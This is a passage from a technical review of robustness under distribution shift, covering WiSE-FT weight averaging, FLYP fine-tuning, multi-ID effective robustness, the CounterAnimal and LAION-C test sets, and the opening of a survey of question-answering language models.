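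Full fine-tuning can lower accuracy under distribution shift even when the head isn't randomly initialized. Wortsman and colleagues started from CLIP's zero-shot classifier, whose weights come from the text encoder, and average accuracy under shift still fell from 73.4% to 68.6%. That classifier is a much better starting point than random weights, but it is still well short of the best classifier for ImageNet, so fine-tuning can still reduce the training loss by changing both the head and the features.

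### Averaging the weights before and after fine-tuning

Wortsman and colleagues found a simple way to recover much of the lost accuracy. Their method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes the model as usual and then averages every weight with its value before fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − a) · θ_pretrained + a · θ_finetuned

With a = 0, this is the zero-shot model, and with a = 1 it is the fine-tuned one. If fine-tuning changed a weight from 0.20 to 0.30, a = 0.5 sets it to 0.25. The result is a single network of the original size, so it costs no more to run. The table gives the results for the same CLIP model as before, with ρ calculated from the same baseline:

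| Model | ImageNet | Average over five shifted sets | ρ on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% | +5.8 |
| Linear probing | 85.2% | 72.6% | +0.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% | −0.1 |
| Zero-shot and linear probing, a = 0.5 | 83.7% | 75.9% | +2.8 |
| Zero-shot and full fine-tuning, a = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% | +1.8 |

Averaging the zero-shot model with the fully fine-tuned one gave higher accuracy on ImageNet and higher average accuracy under shift than either model alone. The averaged model was also more accurate than the zero-shot model on all five shifted sets. But it lost some of CLIP's effective robustness. On ImageNetV2 its ρ is 1.8, less than a third of the zero-shot value, and the smaller gap available at high accuracy explains only part of that drop.

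Choosing one of the two models at random for each image, with equal chances, would give 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% under shift, well below the averaged network. The benefit of averaging is easier to explain for the linear classifier, where averaging weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores. The zero-shot and fine-tuned classifiers make different mistakes, and the zero-shot one tends to be more confident under shift, while the fine-tuned one is more confident on ImageNet. When they disagree, the combined score therefore tends to follow the better model. ImageNetV2 is the exception, since the fine-tuned classifier's prediction prevailed in more of the disagreements there.

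It is more surprising that averaging works for a whole network, because the average of two networks trained from different random weights usually does no better than chance. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and seems to stay in the same region, where accuracy remains high along the straight path between the pretrained and fine-tuned models. But *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that averaging with a = 0.5 didn't bring the usual gain for its fine-tuned CLIP model, possibly because training had moved the weights out of that region.

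WiSE-FT also makes the result less sensitive to training settings. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model for ten epochs with two learning rates, 0.00003 and 0.000003. ImageNet accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points, so someone who looked only at ImageNet could easily choose the worse setting. Varying the other settings they tested never gave a better combination of ID and OOD accuracy than varying the mixing coefficient a.

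Averaging also helps beyond CLIP and ImageNet. On satellite images, wildlife, two CIFAR-10 replicas and two video test sets, it improved accuracy under shift by 1.7 to 23.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning and lowered ID accuracy by at most 0.3 points. With a = 0.8, it also raised accuracy under shift by 2.2 points for a vision transformer pretrained on JFT. That model had no contrastive image-text training, so WiSE-FT doesn't depend on anything specific to CLIP's training method.

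### Fine-tuning with the original loss

Ordinary fine-tuning replaces CLIP's contrastive loss with a classifier's cross-entropy loss. Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) kept the original loss in *Finetune like you pretrain*. Their method, FLYP, turns each label into a caption such as "a photo of a small {class}" and continues training both encoders to match images with captions. It then classifies new images the same way as zero-shot CLIP.

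Across ImageNet's five shifts and two others, FLYP beat full fine-tuning by an average of 4.2 points on OOD data and 1.8 points on ID data. It also beat LP-FT by more than a point on both. Goyal and colleagues then applied weight averaging to each method, and on the resulting ImageNet curves, FLYP had higher OOD accuracy than the other methods at every level of ID accuracy. This is evidence that FLYP has higher effective robustness, because the comparison is at equal ID accuracy, although Goyal and colleagues don't calculate ρ.

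The reason for the gain isn't clear. FLYP updates the text encoder, which ordinary fine-tuning leaves alone, and it uses the similarity between class descriptions. When Goyal and colleagues added both features to a method with cross-entropy, it still did worse than FLYP. They also tried correcting an apparent flaw in FLYP, but this made the results worse. The flaw is that when a batch contains two pictures of dogs, the contrastive loss treats each picture's caption as wrong for the other, even though both captions are equally valid.

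FLYP is relevant to the earlier dispute about captions and images. Fang and colleagues found that the contrastive loss adds little robustness when a model trains from scratch on ImageNet images. In FLYP, the loss did affect robustness when the fine-tuning images were held fixed. The two findings are compatible because FLYP starts from a model that already has robust features, and the loss may influence how much of that robustness remains after fine-tuning.

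### A study in which full fine-tuning did better

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) seems to reverse the result of Kumar and colleagues. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer, pretrained on the full ImageNet collection, on one DomainNet style at a time. They tested it on the other styles throughout training and recorded the peak score. Among seven methods, full fine-tuning had the highest OOD score, at about 73%, and linear probing the lowest, at about 61%. The other five, which train small added modules or a small part of the network, scored close to full fine-tuning.

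We can't tell from these scores what happened to effective robustness, because Li and colleagues fit no trend line. Without one, we don't know what OOD score to expect at each method's ID accuracy. They report that OOD performance closely tracked ordinary accuracy, which would also happen if the models were moving along a line with ρ near zero. Their result is therefore compatible with that of Andreassen and colleagues, whose models gained OOD accuracy while losing ρ.

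The difference in measures doesn't resolve the disagreement with Kumar and colleagues, though, because they also compared plain OOD accuracy. On their version of DomainNet, linear probing was 24 points more accurate than fine-tuning. Choosing the peak can't easily explain the reversal either, because linear probing was still more accurate on average when they chose the stopping point by OOD accuracy.

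The quality of the pretrained features could explain why the two groups' results differ. Kumar and colleagues expect linear probing to outperform full fine-tuning only when the features already suit both the training and the test images. When they repeated the 17-animal task with a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning scored 71% under shift and linear probing scored 66%. Features learned from ImageNet's classes may not suit infographics and quick doodles, which would put linear probing at a serious disadvantage because it keeps the encoder frozen. The experiments also differ in architecture and training data, and neither group has tested which difference matters. For now, the results of Li and colleagues limit the claim that linear probing is safer under large shifts, but they don't refute the mechanism behind it.

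Li and colleagues found that adversarial robustness rose and then fell. On Caltech256, a set of images of everyday objects, it rose to about 25% after 400 training steps and then fell to about 10%, while ordinary accuracy reached about 90%. OOD accuracy levelled off without a similar fall. The pattern looks like the ρ curves of Andreassen and colleagues, but those curves show a residual that falls while accuracy rises, whereas adversarial robustness here is a raw accuracy.

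Robustness to synthetic corruptions can also fade during training. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained from scratch. The early layers' features for clean and corrupted images were most similar near the beginning of training, then became less similar. Freezing those layers early in training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images from 39.2% to 42.5%. Resetting them to an earlier state and continuing with a low learning rate raised it to 43.1%.

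Like WiSE-FT, resetting layers brings back earlier weights. But Andreassen and colleagues found that networks trained from scratch showed no effective robustness on natural shifts at any stage of training, so Yang and colleagues are probably describing a different effect.

### Lost robustness or a different trend line

Linear probing leaves the encoder unchanged, so every feature that made zero-shot CLIP robust is still there, and putting the old classifier back would restore the original ρ. The new classifier uses those features differently. It learns patterns that improve accuracy on ImageNet, but they improve accuracy on ImageNetV2 only about half as much as the trend line predicts. The model is still 5.3 points more accurate on the shifted images than before, so calling this a loss of robustness without qualification is misleading.

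Full fine-tuning does more damage, lowering CLIP's accuracy by 9 points on renditions and 12 on ImageNet-A. The success of WiSE-FT shows that a model can reach high ImageNet accuracy without this loss. It doesn't show that the fine-tuned network still had the lost ability, because averaging mixes the original weights back in.

The idea that a fine-tuned model moves onto the line of its new training data fits the ImageNetV2 results well. It also follows from Fang and colleagues' finding that models trained on the same images mostly share a trend, with or without captions. On other shifts, the model moves only part of the way. The converged JFT models were still above the line on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, and CLIP made unusual mistakes even after linear probing. These results are consistent with a fine-tuned model lying between the lines of its pretraining and fine-tuning data, just as models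 trained on Nguyen and colleagues' mixtures lie between the lines of the datasets that were mixed.

Fine-tuning also changes what ImageNet accuracy measures. Before fine-tuning, CLIP's ImageNet score may have been low relative to its general ability, as with the models that Miller and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 without training them on it. Afterwards, ImageNet is its in-distribution test. Some of the fall in ρ may therefore come from this change in the comparison rather than in how the model responds to shifted images. *Interpreting CLIP* supports this suspicion, noting that no model stands out when the in-distribution test comes from YFCC instead of ImageNet.

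## Re-measurement with other test sets: does CLIP's advantage remain?

The choice of in-distribution test set can reverse a comparison of robustness. Shi and colleagues showed this with 36 models trained on ImageNet and 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, the captioned Flickr images from the controlled experiments. When they plotted accuracy on ImageNetV2 against accuracy on ImageNet, each group followed its own line. The YFCC line was higher except at very low accuracies, consistent with Fang and colleagues' earlier findings. When they instead plotted ImageNetV2 accuracy against accuracy on held-out YFCC images, the ImageNet models had the higher line over most of the range.

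Each group of models looks more robust when the ID test set comes from the other group's training data, because its ID accuracy is then low relative to its general ability. Most measurements of CLIP's effective robustness use ImageNet as the ID test set, so they may overstate it.

### A baseline with two inputs

Shi and colleagues propose to control for accuracy on both ID test sets at once. Their baseline function is

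β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b)

Here x and y are a model's accuracies on the two test sets, and ordinary least squares determines the weights w_x and w_y and the intercept b. Setting w_y = 0 gives the usual single-ID baseline. With two inputs, the trend line becomes a plane in a three-dimensional plot. Multi-ID effective robustness is a model's OOD accuracy minus β(x, y).

The method needs an ID test set for each training dataset, but web collections come with text instead of class labels. Shi and colleagues generated labels by matching text to class names, as Fang and colleagues had done for their YFCC classifier. They searched the tags of YFCC images and the whole text of LAION images. From each class with at least 100 matching images, they removed 50 from the training data to use for testing. This gave 22,550 test images in 451 classes for YFCC and 20,400 in 408 classes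 for LAION.

To fit the plane, they needed models with many combinations of the two accuracies. They trained some on random fractions of one dataset, from 5% to 50%, and others on mixtures of ImageNet with YFCC or LAION. The LAION models used up to 15 million image-text pairs. They fitted the plane to all these models, so ρ in this study is the distance from a baseline for the whole collection, whereas Taori and colleagues had fitted their baseline only to standard ImageNet models.

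The comparison of ImageNet with LAION has 107 models, of which 37 trained only on ImageNet, 14 only on LAION and 56 on mixtures:

| Shifted test set | R², ImageNet accuracy only | R², both accuracies | ρ of LAION models, ImageNet accuracy only | ρ of LAION models, both accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | +1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | +9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | +8.71 | −1.10 |
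| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | +4.24 | +1.77 |
| Average | – | – | +5.96 | 0.00 |

When the baseline includes both accuracies, the LAION models' average advantage falls to zero. The exact zero is partly a coincidence, because a small positive value on ObjectNet cancels small negative ones elsewhere. The ImageNet models' average ρ rises from −5.05 to −0.02, which nearly closes the 11-point gap between the two groups. The YFCC models' average falls from 2.59 to 0.77.

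The improvement in fit is largest on renditions and sketches. ImageNet accuracy alone explains only about a fifth of the variation on ImageNet-R, because models with the same ImageNet accuracy can differ greatly in how well they recognise drawings. ImageNet and LAION accuracy together explain nearly all of it. With YFCC in place of LAION, the fit on ImageNet-R was already fairly good using ImageNet accuracy alone (R² of 0.879, compared with 0.965 using both accuracies).

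The same method explains why ImageNet classifiers tested on CIFAR-10 were well above the usual line in Miller and colleagues' survey. Shi and colleagues repeated this comparison with 148 models and three CIFAR-like shifted sets. ImageNet models had an average ρ of 2.58 points when CIFAR-10 was the only ID test set, and 0.04 when ImageNet accuracy was included. These models were trained without captions or a text encoder, so a mismatched ID test set can produce apparent robustness in ordinary classifiers too.

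### Two lines or one plane

Fang and colleagues concluded that pretraining data determines the position of a model's trend line, while Shi and colleagues concluded that CLIP has no extra effective robustness. Both conclusions can describe the same results, even though they sound contradictory.

Let X and Y be the logits of a model's accuracies on ImageNet and on a web test set, and Z the logit of its OOD accuracy. Suppose every model lies on the plane Z = w_x·X + w_y·Y + b. Suppose also that ImageNet models do worse on the web images, with Y = X − d, and that web-trained models do better on them, with Y = X + d. Substituting for Y gives

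- Z = (w_x + w_y)·X + b − w_y·d for ImageNet models
- Z = (w_x + w_y)·X + b + w_y·d for web-trained models

When we plot OOD accuracy against ImageNet accuracy alone, the plane becomes two parallel lines, with the web-trained models higher by 2·w_y·d. When we plot it against web accuracy instead, the ImageNet-trained models are higher by 2·w_x·d. The order of the two groups therefore reverses whenever both weights are positive.

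Here are four invented models for w_x = w_y = 0.5, b = −0.6 and d = 0.5:

| Model | ImageNet | Web test set | Shifted test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-trained, weaker | 60.0% | 47.6% | 39.1% |
| Web-trained, stronger | 60.0% | 71.2% | 51.4% |
| ImageNet-trained, stronger | 71.2% | 60.0% | 51.4% |
| Web-trained, weaker | 47.6% | 60.0% | 39.1% |

Among models with 60% ImageNet accuracy, the web-trained model is 12 points more accurate under distribution shift than the ImageNet-trained one, but this advantage reverses to 12 points in favor of the ImageNet-trained model when the two are matched at 60% accuracy on web data. All four models have a multi-ID effective robustness (ρ) of exactly zero, because this measure accounts for accuracy on both ImageNet and web data.

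The real data don't always show a full reversal. On ImageNet-R, which contains renditions of objects, the YFCC models are ahead of the ImageNet models at equal ImageNet accuracy and about level with them at equal YFCC accuracy. In the derivation above, this happens when w_x is close to zero, so that ImageNet accuracy adds little to the prediction once we know YFCC accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues' linear model of dataset mixing also leads to a plane, even when the lines have different slopes. In that model, the probit of accuracy is proportional to the cosine between the test and training directions, and a mixture's direction is a weighted sum of its two sources' directions. Only the part of the OOD direction that lies in the plane of those two directions can then affect accuracy, and that part is itself a weighted sum of the two ID directions. It follows that

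Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = c₁ · Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + c₂ · Φ⁻¹(acc₂)

with the same c₁ and c₂ for every mixture. This holds however well the web data suits the shifted test. The web-trained models could be far better on sketches than ImageNet models of equal ImageNet accuracy, and their multi-ID ρ would still be zero. Multi-ID effective robustness therefore can't measure the benefit of better-suited data. It measures what remains after accounting for that benefit, such as an effect of the loss function. A value near zero supports the view that the training data is responsible for CLIP's height above the ImageNet line.

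### Does the second test set explain the difference or absorb it?

Adding a second input to a regression can improve the fit without explaining anything. Suppose y were 1 for web-trained models and 0 for ImageNet models. The regression would then give each group its own intercept, so the average ρ of each group would fall to about zero and R² would rise sharply. Accuracy on web images can partly act as such a marker because, relative to ImageNet accuracy, it is high for LAION models and low for ImageNet models. The group averages near zero are therefore weak evidence by themselves, especially since the plane was fitted to the same models.

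The mixed models provide a better test, since a variable that only marks which of two groups a model belongs to can't predict where a model trained on both will fall. When Shi and colleagues excluded the models trained on ImageNet-LAION mixtures from the fit, the plane still predicted those models' accuracy with an average error of 0.5 points on ImageNetV2, 1.6 on ImageNet-R, 2.6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 2.9 on ObjectNet. Including them reduced the ObjectNet error to 1.5 points and the other errors by less. So the second accuracy does help predict how models between the two groups behave.

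They also applied the planes to models they had not used in any fit. These included OpenCLIP, a public reimplementation of CLIP, and SLIP, which combines CLIP's loss with SimCLR's image-only loss. Others were CLIP models trained on YFCC or LAION and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, with or without WiSE-FT's weight averaging.

| Model | Pretraining data | Average ρ, single-ID | Average ρ, multi-ID | ρ on ImageNet-R, single-ID | ρ on ImageNet-R, multi-ID |
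|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | LAION | +22.6 | +1.3 | +39.8 | +7.5 |
| OpenCLIP | YFCC | +6.0 | +1.3 | +9.0 | +3.1 |
| CLIP from SLIP's developers | YFCC | +5.4 | −1.3 | +6.5 | −1.9 |
| SLIP | YFCC | +10.6 | +3.2 | +14.5 | +5.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | LAION | −1.3 | +2.0 | −4.5 | +2.3 |
| WiSE-FT | LAION | +8.3 | +4.7 | +13.1 | +7.4 |
| WiSE-FT | YFCC | +3.3 | +1.6 | +3.6 | +1.8 |

The most impressive result is for the OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-400M, which has over 25 times as many pairs as the training set of any LAION model in the fit. The plane still removes most of this model's apparent advantage. On ImageNet-Sketch, ρ falls from 38.9 to −1.3. On ImageNet-R, 7.5 points remain, much more than the average error of 1.3 within the fit. They could be real robustness, or the plane may be less accurate for models so much stronger than those used to fit it.

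SLIP's developers also trained ordinary CLIP models on the same YFCC pairs, and SLIP's average multi-ID ρ is 4.5 points higher. This suggests that the image-only loss adds some robustness beyond what the dataset provides. Shi and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, because SimCLR's altered images may amount to a different training distribution. The result also varies by shift, with almost no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and 5 points on ObjectNet.

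WiSE-FT has the largest remaining average effective robustness, mainly because of ImageNet-Sketch, where its LAION version is 10.2 points above the plane. Its training distribution is hard to define because the averaged weights didn't come directly from training on any dataset. Ordinary fine-tuning of the LAION models gives a multi-ID ρ of 7.5 on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with a single-ID ρ of 3.5, so adding the second ID test set makes the prediction worse in this case. The plane therefore doesn't hold for every way of producing a model.

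The composition of the web test sets also affects what they control for. Shi and colleagues assume that ImageNet, YFCC and LAION resemble one another more than any of them resembles a set of sketches. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that renditions are much more common in LAION than in ImageNet, so the held-out LAION images probably include drawings too. If so, controlling for LAION accuracy partly controls for the ability to recognise drawings, which ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch also test. That would help explain why the second input improves the fit so much on those two sets. It would also make it hard to interpret zero effective robustness as a lack of robustness to drawings.

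Automatic labels may favour caption-trained models too. If captions often use a class name for something else, a CLIP model trained on them may learn that other meaning, and its answer will be scored as correct because the test labels also come from text. Shi and colleagues accept that human labelling could give better test sets, but argue that the automatic labels already work reasonably well.

The method works only when the training data is known. OpenAI's image-text pairs are private, so the multi-ID ρ of the original CLIP models remains unknown. OpenCLIP is a reasonable substitute, though its training set is different. The method also compares two training datasets at a time, and each additional dataset would require another test set and more models for the fit.

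For models trained on the same data, single-ID and multi-ID ρ can give very different rankings. Among LAION models tested on ImageNetV2, Shi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.49 between the two when single-ID ρ used LAION as the ID test set. They therefore recommend multi-ID ρ for comparing models trained on different datasets and don't intend it to replace single-ID ρ for models trained on the same one.

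The multi-ID result challenges the claim that CLIP loses less accuracy than expected on data outside its own training distribution. It doesn't change the accuracies that Radford and colleagues measured. Someone who has to classify sketches, and can choose between zero-shot CLIP and a ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet accuracy, should still choose CLIP.

### How low accuracy can produce effective robustness

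Mixing random guesses into a model's answers can raise its effective robustness, and this can affect finished models as well as half-trained ones. Take the illustrative trend line with w = 1 and b = −0.6, and an ordinary model on that line with 76% ID accuracy and 63.5% OOD accuracy. Now replace a share of its answers with random guesses. With many classes, the guesses are almost never right, so both accuracies fall by the same proportion:

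| Share of random answers | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | ρ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.0% | 63.5% | 63.5% | 0 |
| 25% | 57.0% | 47.6% | 42.1% | +5.5 |
| 50% | 38.0% | 31.7% | 25.2% | +6.6 |
| 75% | 19.0% | 15.9% | 11.4% | +4.5 |
| 90% | 7.6% | 6.3% | 4.3% | +2.0 |

Replacing half the answers raises effective robustness ρ by 6.6 points, although the model is no more resistant to the shift. Its relative robustness τ is −31.7 points.

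The artefact comes from the shape of the trend line. Random answers leave the ratio of OOD to ID accuracy at 0.835. When accuracy is low, logit(x) is close to ln(x), so a line with w = 1 predicts a ratio near e^b, or 0.55 here. The predicted OOD accuracy therefore falls faster than the model's actual OOD accuracy. A second ID test set doesn't remove the problem, because random answers lower both ID accuracies together.

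A CLIP model trained on a small web dataset could resemble this mixture without any random guessing. If it recognises half the classes as well as an ordinary 76% model and has learned nothing about the rest, it also scores 38% and 31.7%. Such uneven knowledge is plausible because web captions mention some ImageNet classes very rarely. This is a reason for caution about small-scale experiments, in which CLIP models often score below 40% on ImageNet. Shi and colleagues reduce the risk by excluding CLIP models below 5% and testing only on classes that occur often enough in the web data.

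High accuracy does not rule out a mixture. Taori and colleagues singled out outliers above 76%, the accuracy of a ResNet-50, but a model that always fails on some images can reach that level too. Suppose a model performs like an ordinary model with 90% accuracy on 84.4% of the images and always fails on the rest, perhaps because it misunderstands some class names. It would score 76% on the ID test and 70.2% under shift, almost exactly CLIP's results on ImageNet and ImageNetV2.

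CLIP's behaviour in fine-tuning suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. If a new classifier mainly corrected misunderstood class names, ImageNetV2 accuracy should rise by about 0.92 points for each point gained on ImageNet. Linear probing raised ImageNetV2 accuracy by 5.3 points and ImageNet accuracy by 8.6, a ratio of only 0.62. Such a mixture also couldn't produce CLIP's much larger advantages on sketches and renditions, because there are far too many of these images that only CLIP recognises.

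### CounterAnimal and CLIP's own spurious cues

The usual shifted test sets may also favour CLIP. Researchers designed them to expose the weaknesses of ImageNet models, and CLIP may depend on other misleading patterns that these tests don't reveal. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces CounterAnimal, a test set for finding such patterns in the backgrounds of animal photographs.

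They collected 300 to 800 recent photographs of each of many ImageNet animals from iNaturalist, removed poor or ambiguous ones, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then tested a CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, on each combination of animal and background. If accuracy for an animal differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds, they put the photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a "hard" group. The resulting dataset covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The CLIP model recognises 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% of those in trees.

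The easy group plays the part of the ID test set here, so the informative comparison is between models with similar easy accuracy. Wang and colleagues used the single template "A photo of a {label}." for their main results and repeated the test with the prompts that OpenAI uses for CLIP:

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Easy, OpenAI's prompts | Hard, OpenAI's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
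| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to build the test) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 66.7% | 43.2% |
| VGG-11 | ImageNet | 73.4% | 56.1% | – | – |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 76.2% | 58.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's pairs | 73.1% | 56.6% | 76.6% | 60.6% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | – | – |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | – | – |
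| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp | 89.3% | 79.9% | 89.6% | 81.2% |

CLIP models don't show the large advantage here that they have on other test sets. Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to these backgrounds. With the single template, most of the CLIP models in the table are about 2 to 4 points less accurate on the hard group than an ImageNet model with similar easy accuracy, although OpenAI's ViT-B/16 is level with VGG-11. With OpenAI's prompts, the differences nearly disappear, except for the model used to select the photographs. VGG-13, also an ImageNet model, scores 75.3% on the easy group and 58.4% on the hard group, close to the LAION-trained ViT-B/16 with these prompts. The results are therefore better evidence that CLIP has no advantage than that ImageNet models have one.

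Even a small deficit is hard to interpret because of how Wang and colleagues selected the images. They chose the hard group for its effect on one CLIP model, so the selection partly guarantees that model's 30-point drop. It also puts models that make similar mistakes at a disadvantage, as does ImageNet-A, which consists of images that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. When they study the effects of scale, they leave out the selecting CLIP model's architecture and training set, but the other CLIP models may still share many of its mistakes. Wang and colleagues defend the selection as necessary to test CLIP's own weaknesses.

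Among the remaining CLIP models, accuracy generally dropped less for larger networks, but larger datasets did not consistently help. Training the ViT-B/16 on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M reduced the drop only from 20.9 to 20.0 points, while a model of the same size trained on 2 billion strictly filtered pairs dropped 14.4 points. This agrees with the earlier evidence that the content of the training data matters more than its quantity.

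Researchers also dispute whether the backgrounds cause the drops. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested CLIP models on CounterAnimal with and without a method that masks out the background. The gap between the groups stayed at about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and about 6 for a larger model trained on 5 billion filtered pairs. If reliance on the background were the only cause, masking the background should have closed those gaps. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) traced CLIP's errors to image regions and attributed the errors mainly to changes in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar species.

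Some of Wang and colleagues' results fit this objection. Several of the largest drops are for snakes and lizards, which are easy to confuse with related species. The LAION-trained ViT-B/16 recognises 82% of water snakes in water and 14% of those on the ground. The background may help to distinguish one snake species from another, but a snake on land may also be posed differently or photographed from closer up. CounterAnimal doesn't control for such differences.

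Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect CLIP to rely on backgrounds. They analyse linear image and text encoders with a simplified contrastive loss. Each training image has one feature that truly indicates the class and another, such as its background, that almost always agrees with the class. If the misleading feature is strong and has little noise, the encoders align it with the captions, and the model then fails on images where the two features disagree. An experiment gave a similar result when each of nine object classes had its own artificial background colour in 80% of the training images. Fine-tuning with CLIP's loss was no more robust to a change of colours than ordinary fine-tuning, and mentioning the colour in the caption didn't help. This matches Fang and colleagues' finding that the contrastive loss contributes little.

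*From What to How* (2025) used a different test of spurious cues and found CLIP more robust than linear classifiers. The test measured how well models separate true images of a class from misleading ones, including 50 known artefacts of particular datasets. CLIP was much worse when class names were ambiguous or images contained text. Which type of model appears to rely more on spurious cues therefore depends on which cues the test includes.

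### LAION-C and unfamiliar distortions

CounterAnimal shows ordinary animals in plausible places, and web-trained models have probably seen many similar photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed *LAION-C* to be unfamiliar even to models trained on billions of web images. They were responding to the saturation of ImageNet-C, a standard set of synthetic corruptions such as blur, noise and JPEG compression. Such corruptions are common on the web, and they easily found examples in LAION.

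LAION-C applies six artificial distortions to images from ImageNet's validation set:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with another picture of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways and moves its colour channels apart.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short, bent line segments.
- Geometric shapes covers it with hundreds of overlapping figures.
- Stickers covers it with small patches from other images.
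- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.

Each distortion has five levels of intensity. To make the test manageable for people, Li and colleagues merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as bird, boat and chair, with 273 images per class. The full set has about 131,000 distorted images. The distortions are synthetic, so the results don't apply directly to the natural shifts for which researchers normally calculate ρ.

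Besides searching for examples, Li and colleagues checked in two ways whether LAION-C's distortions were unfamiliar. They first measured the Fréchet inception distance, which is larger when the image features of two datasets are distributed more differently. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Models were also less accurate on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. Neither result proves that the distortions were unfamiliar, since a strong distortion can increase the distance and lower accuracy simply by destroying information, and the features used to compute the distance came from a CLIP model. But much of the information survives, because fine-tuning one large vision transformer on distorted training images raised its accuracy from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics.

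The results give no sign of a general advantage for CLIP pretraining:

| Model | Pretraining | ImageNet | LAION-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None beyond ImageNet | 81.2% | 19.9% |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP on LAION | 85.4% | 36.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels of the full ImageNet collection | 85.5% | 47.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | CLIP on LAION | 87.6% | 42.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP on OpenAI's pairs | 88.3% | 57.8% |
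| Best human participant | – | – | 55.2% |

At 85% ImageNet accuracy, the CLIP-pretrained transformer is almost 11 points worse on LAION-C than a ViT-B/16 pretrained on labels. This gap can't be attributed to pretraining, because the two models also use different patch sizes, which could affect how well they handle the distortions. But it does show that ImageNet accuracy is a poor predictor of LAION-C accuracy. A ConvNeXt-B with higher ImageNet accuracy than the ViT-B/16 also does worse on LAION-C. Without a tight trend line, any ρ for this test set would be imprecise.

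The CLIP models in this table also aren't zero-shot, which is a more serious limit on what it can show about CLIP's advantage. Li and colleagues tested versions fine-tuned on ImageNet, and ordinary fine-tuning had already removed nearly all of CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNetV2. A fair test would run the zero-shot models on the same images and compare them with ImageNet classifiers of equal ID accuracy.

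Nineteen people also took the test in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to view each image. They averaged 47.0%, while the best model, a very large vision transformer called EVA-G, scored 67.5%. Li and colleagues see this as evidence of real progress on unexpected inputs, but some of that progress may come from cues that people don't use. In the sticker images, patches hide 66% to 92% of the object, and the researchers suggest that models identify it partly from the visible background. Relying on the background would lower a model's score on CounterAnimal, where the hard photographs show animals in less common surroundings.

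## Language models: how pretraining data sets loss-to-loss curves

CLIP's position above the ImageNet line depends largely on its pretraining data. Language models are trained on very different collections of text, so pretraining data might likewise determine how well their performance on one dataset carries over to another. The first large survey used question answering, which required little change to the design of the image studies.

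### Question-answering models

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) evaluated more than 350 models on 16 datasets. The in-distribution dataset was SQuAD, which has questions about Wikipedia passages. The other 15 drew on sources such as news articles, Amazon reviews, school exams and medical papers. The score was F1, which measures the word overlap between a model's answer and the correct one. Humans score about 95 on SQuAD.

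The models had between 11 million and 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The standard way to adapt them was to add an output layer that marks where the answer starts and ends in the passage, then fine-tune the whole network on SQuAD. Awadalla and colleagues fitted the baseline to these fully fine-tuned models and looked for variations that moved a model above it:

| Variation | Effective robustness |
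|---|---|
| Three kinds of transformer architecture | No visible difference |
| Model size, within the BERT and GPT-2 families | No strong correlation |
| Fine-tuning only a small share of the weights | No noticeable gain |
| Two training methods designed for robustness | No noticeable gain |
| Fine-tuning on a few examples, with the added output layer | Similar to full fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning on a few examples to write the answer as text | Higher |
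| In-context learning | Well above the baseline |
| Zero-shot use | Well above the baseline |

In-context learning puts a few solved examples in the model's input and leaves its weights unchanged. The best fully fine-tuned model scored over 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model, but the two were about equal on the shifted datasets. For GPT models, increasing the number of fine-tuning examples from 16 to 1,024 improved the SQuAD score and lowered effective robustness, much as fine-tuning on ImageNet did for CLIP.

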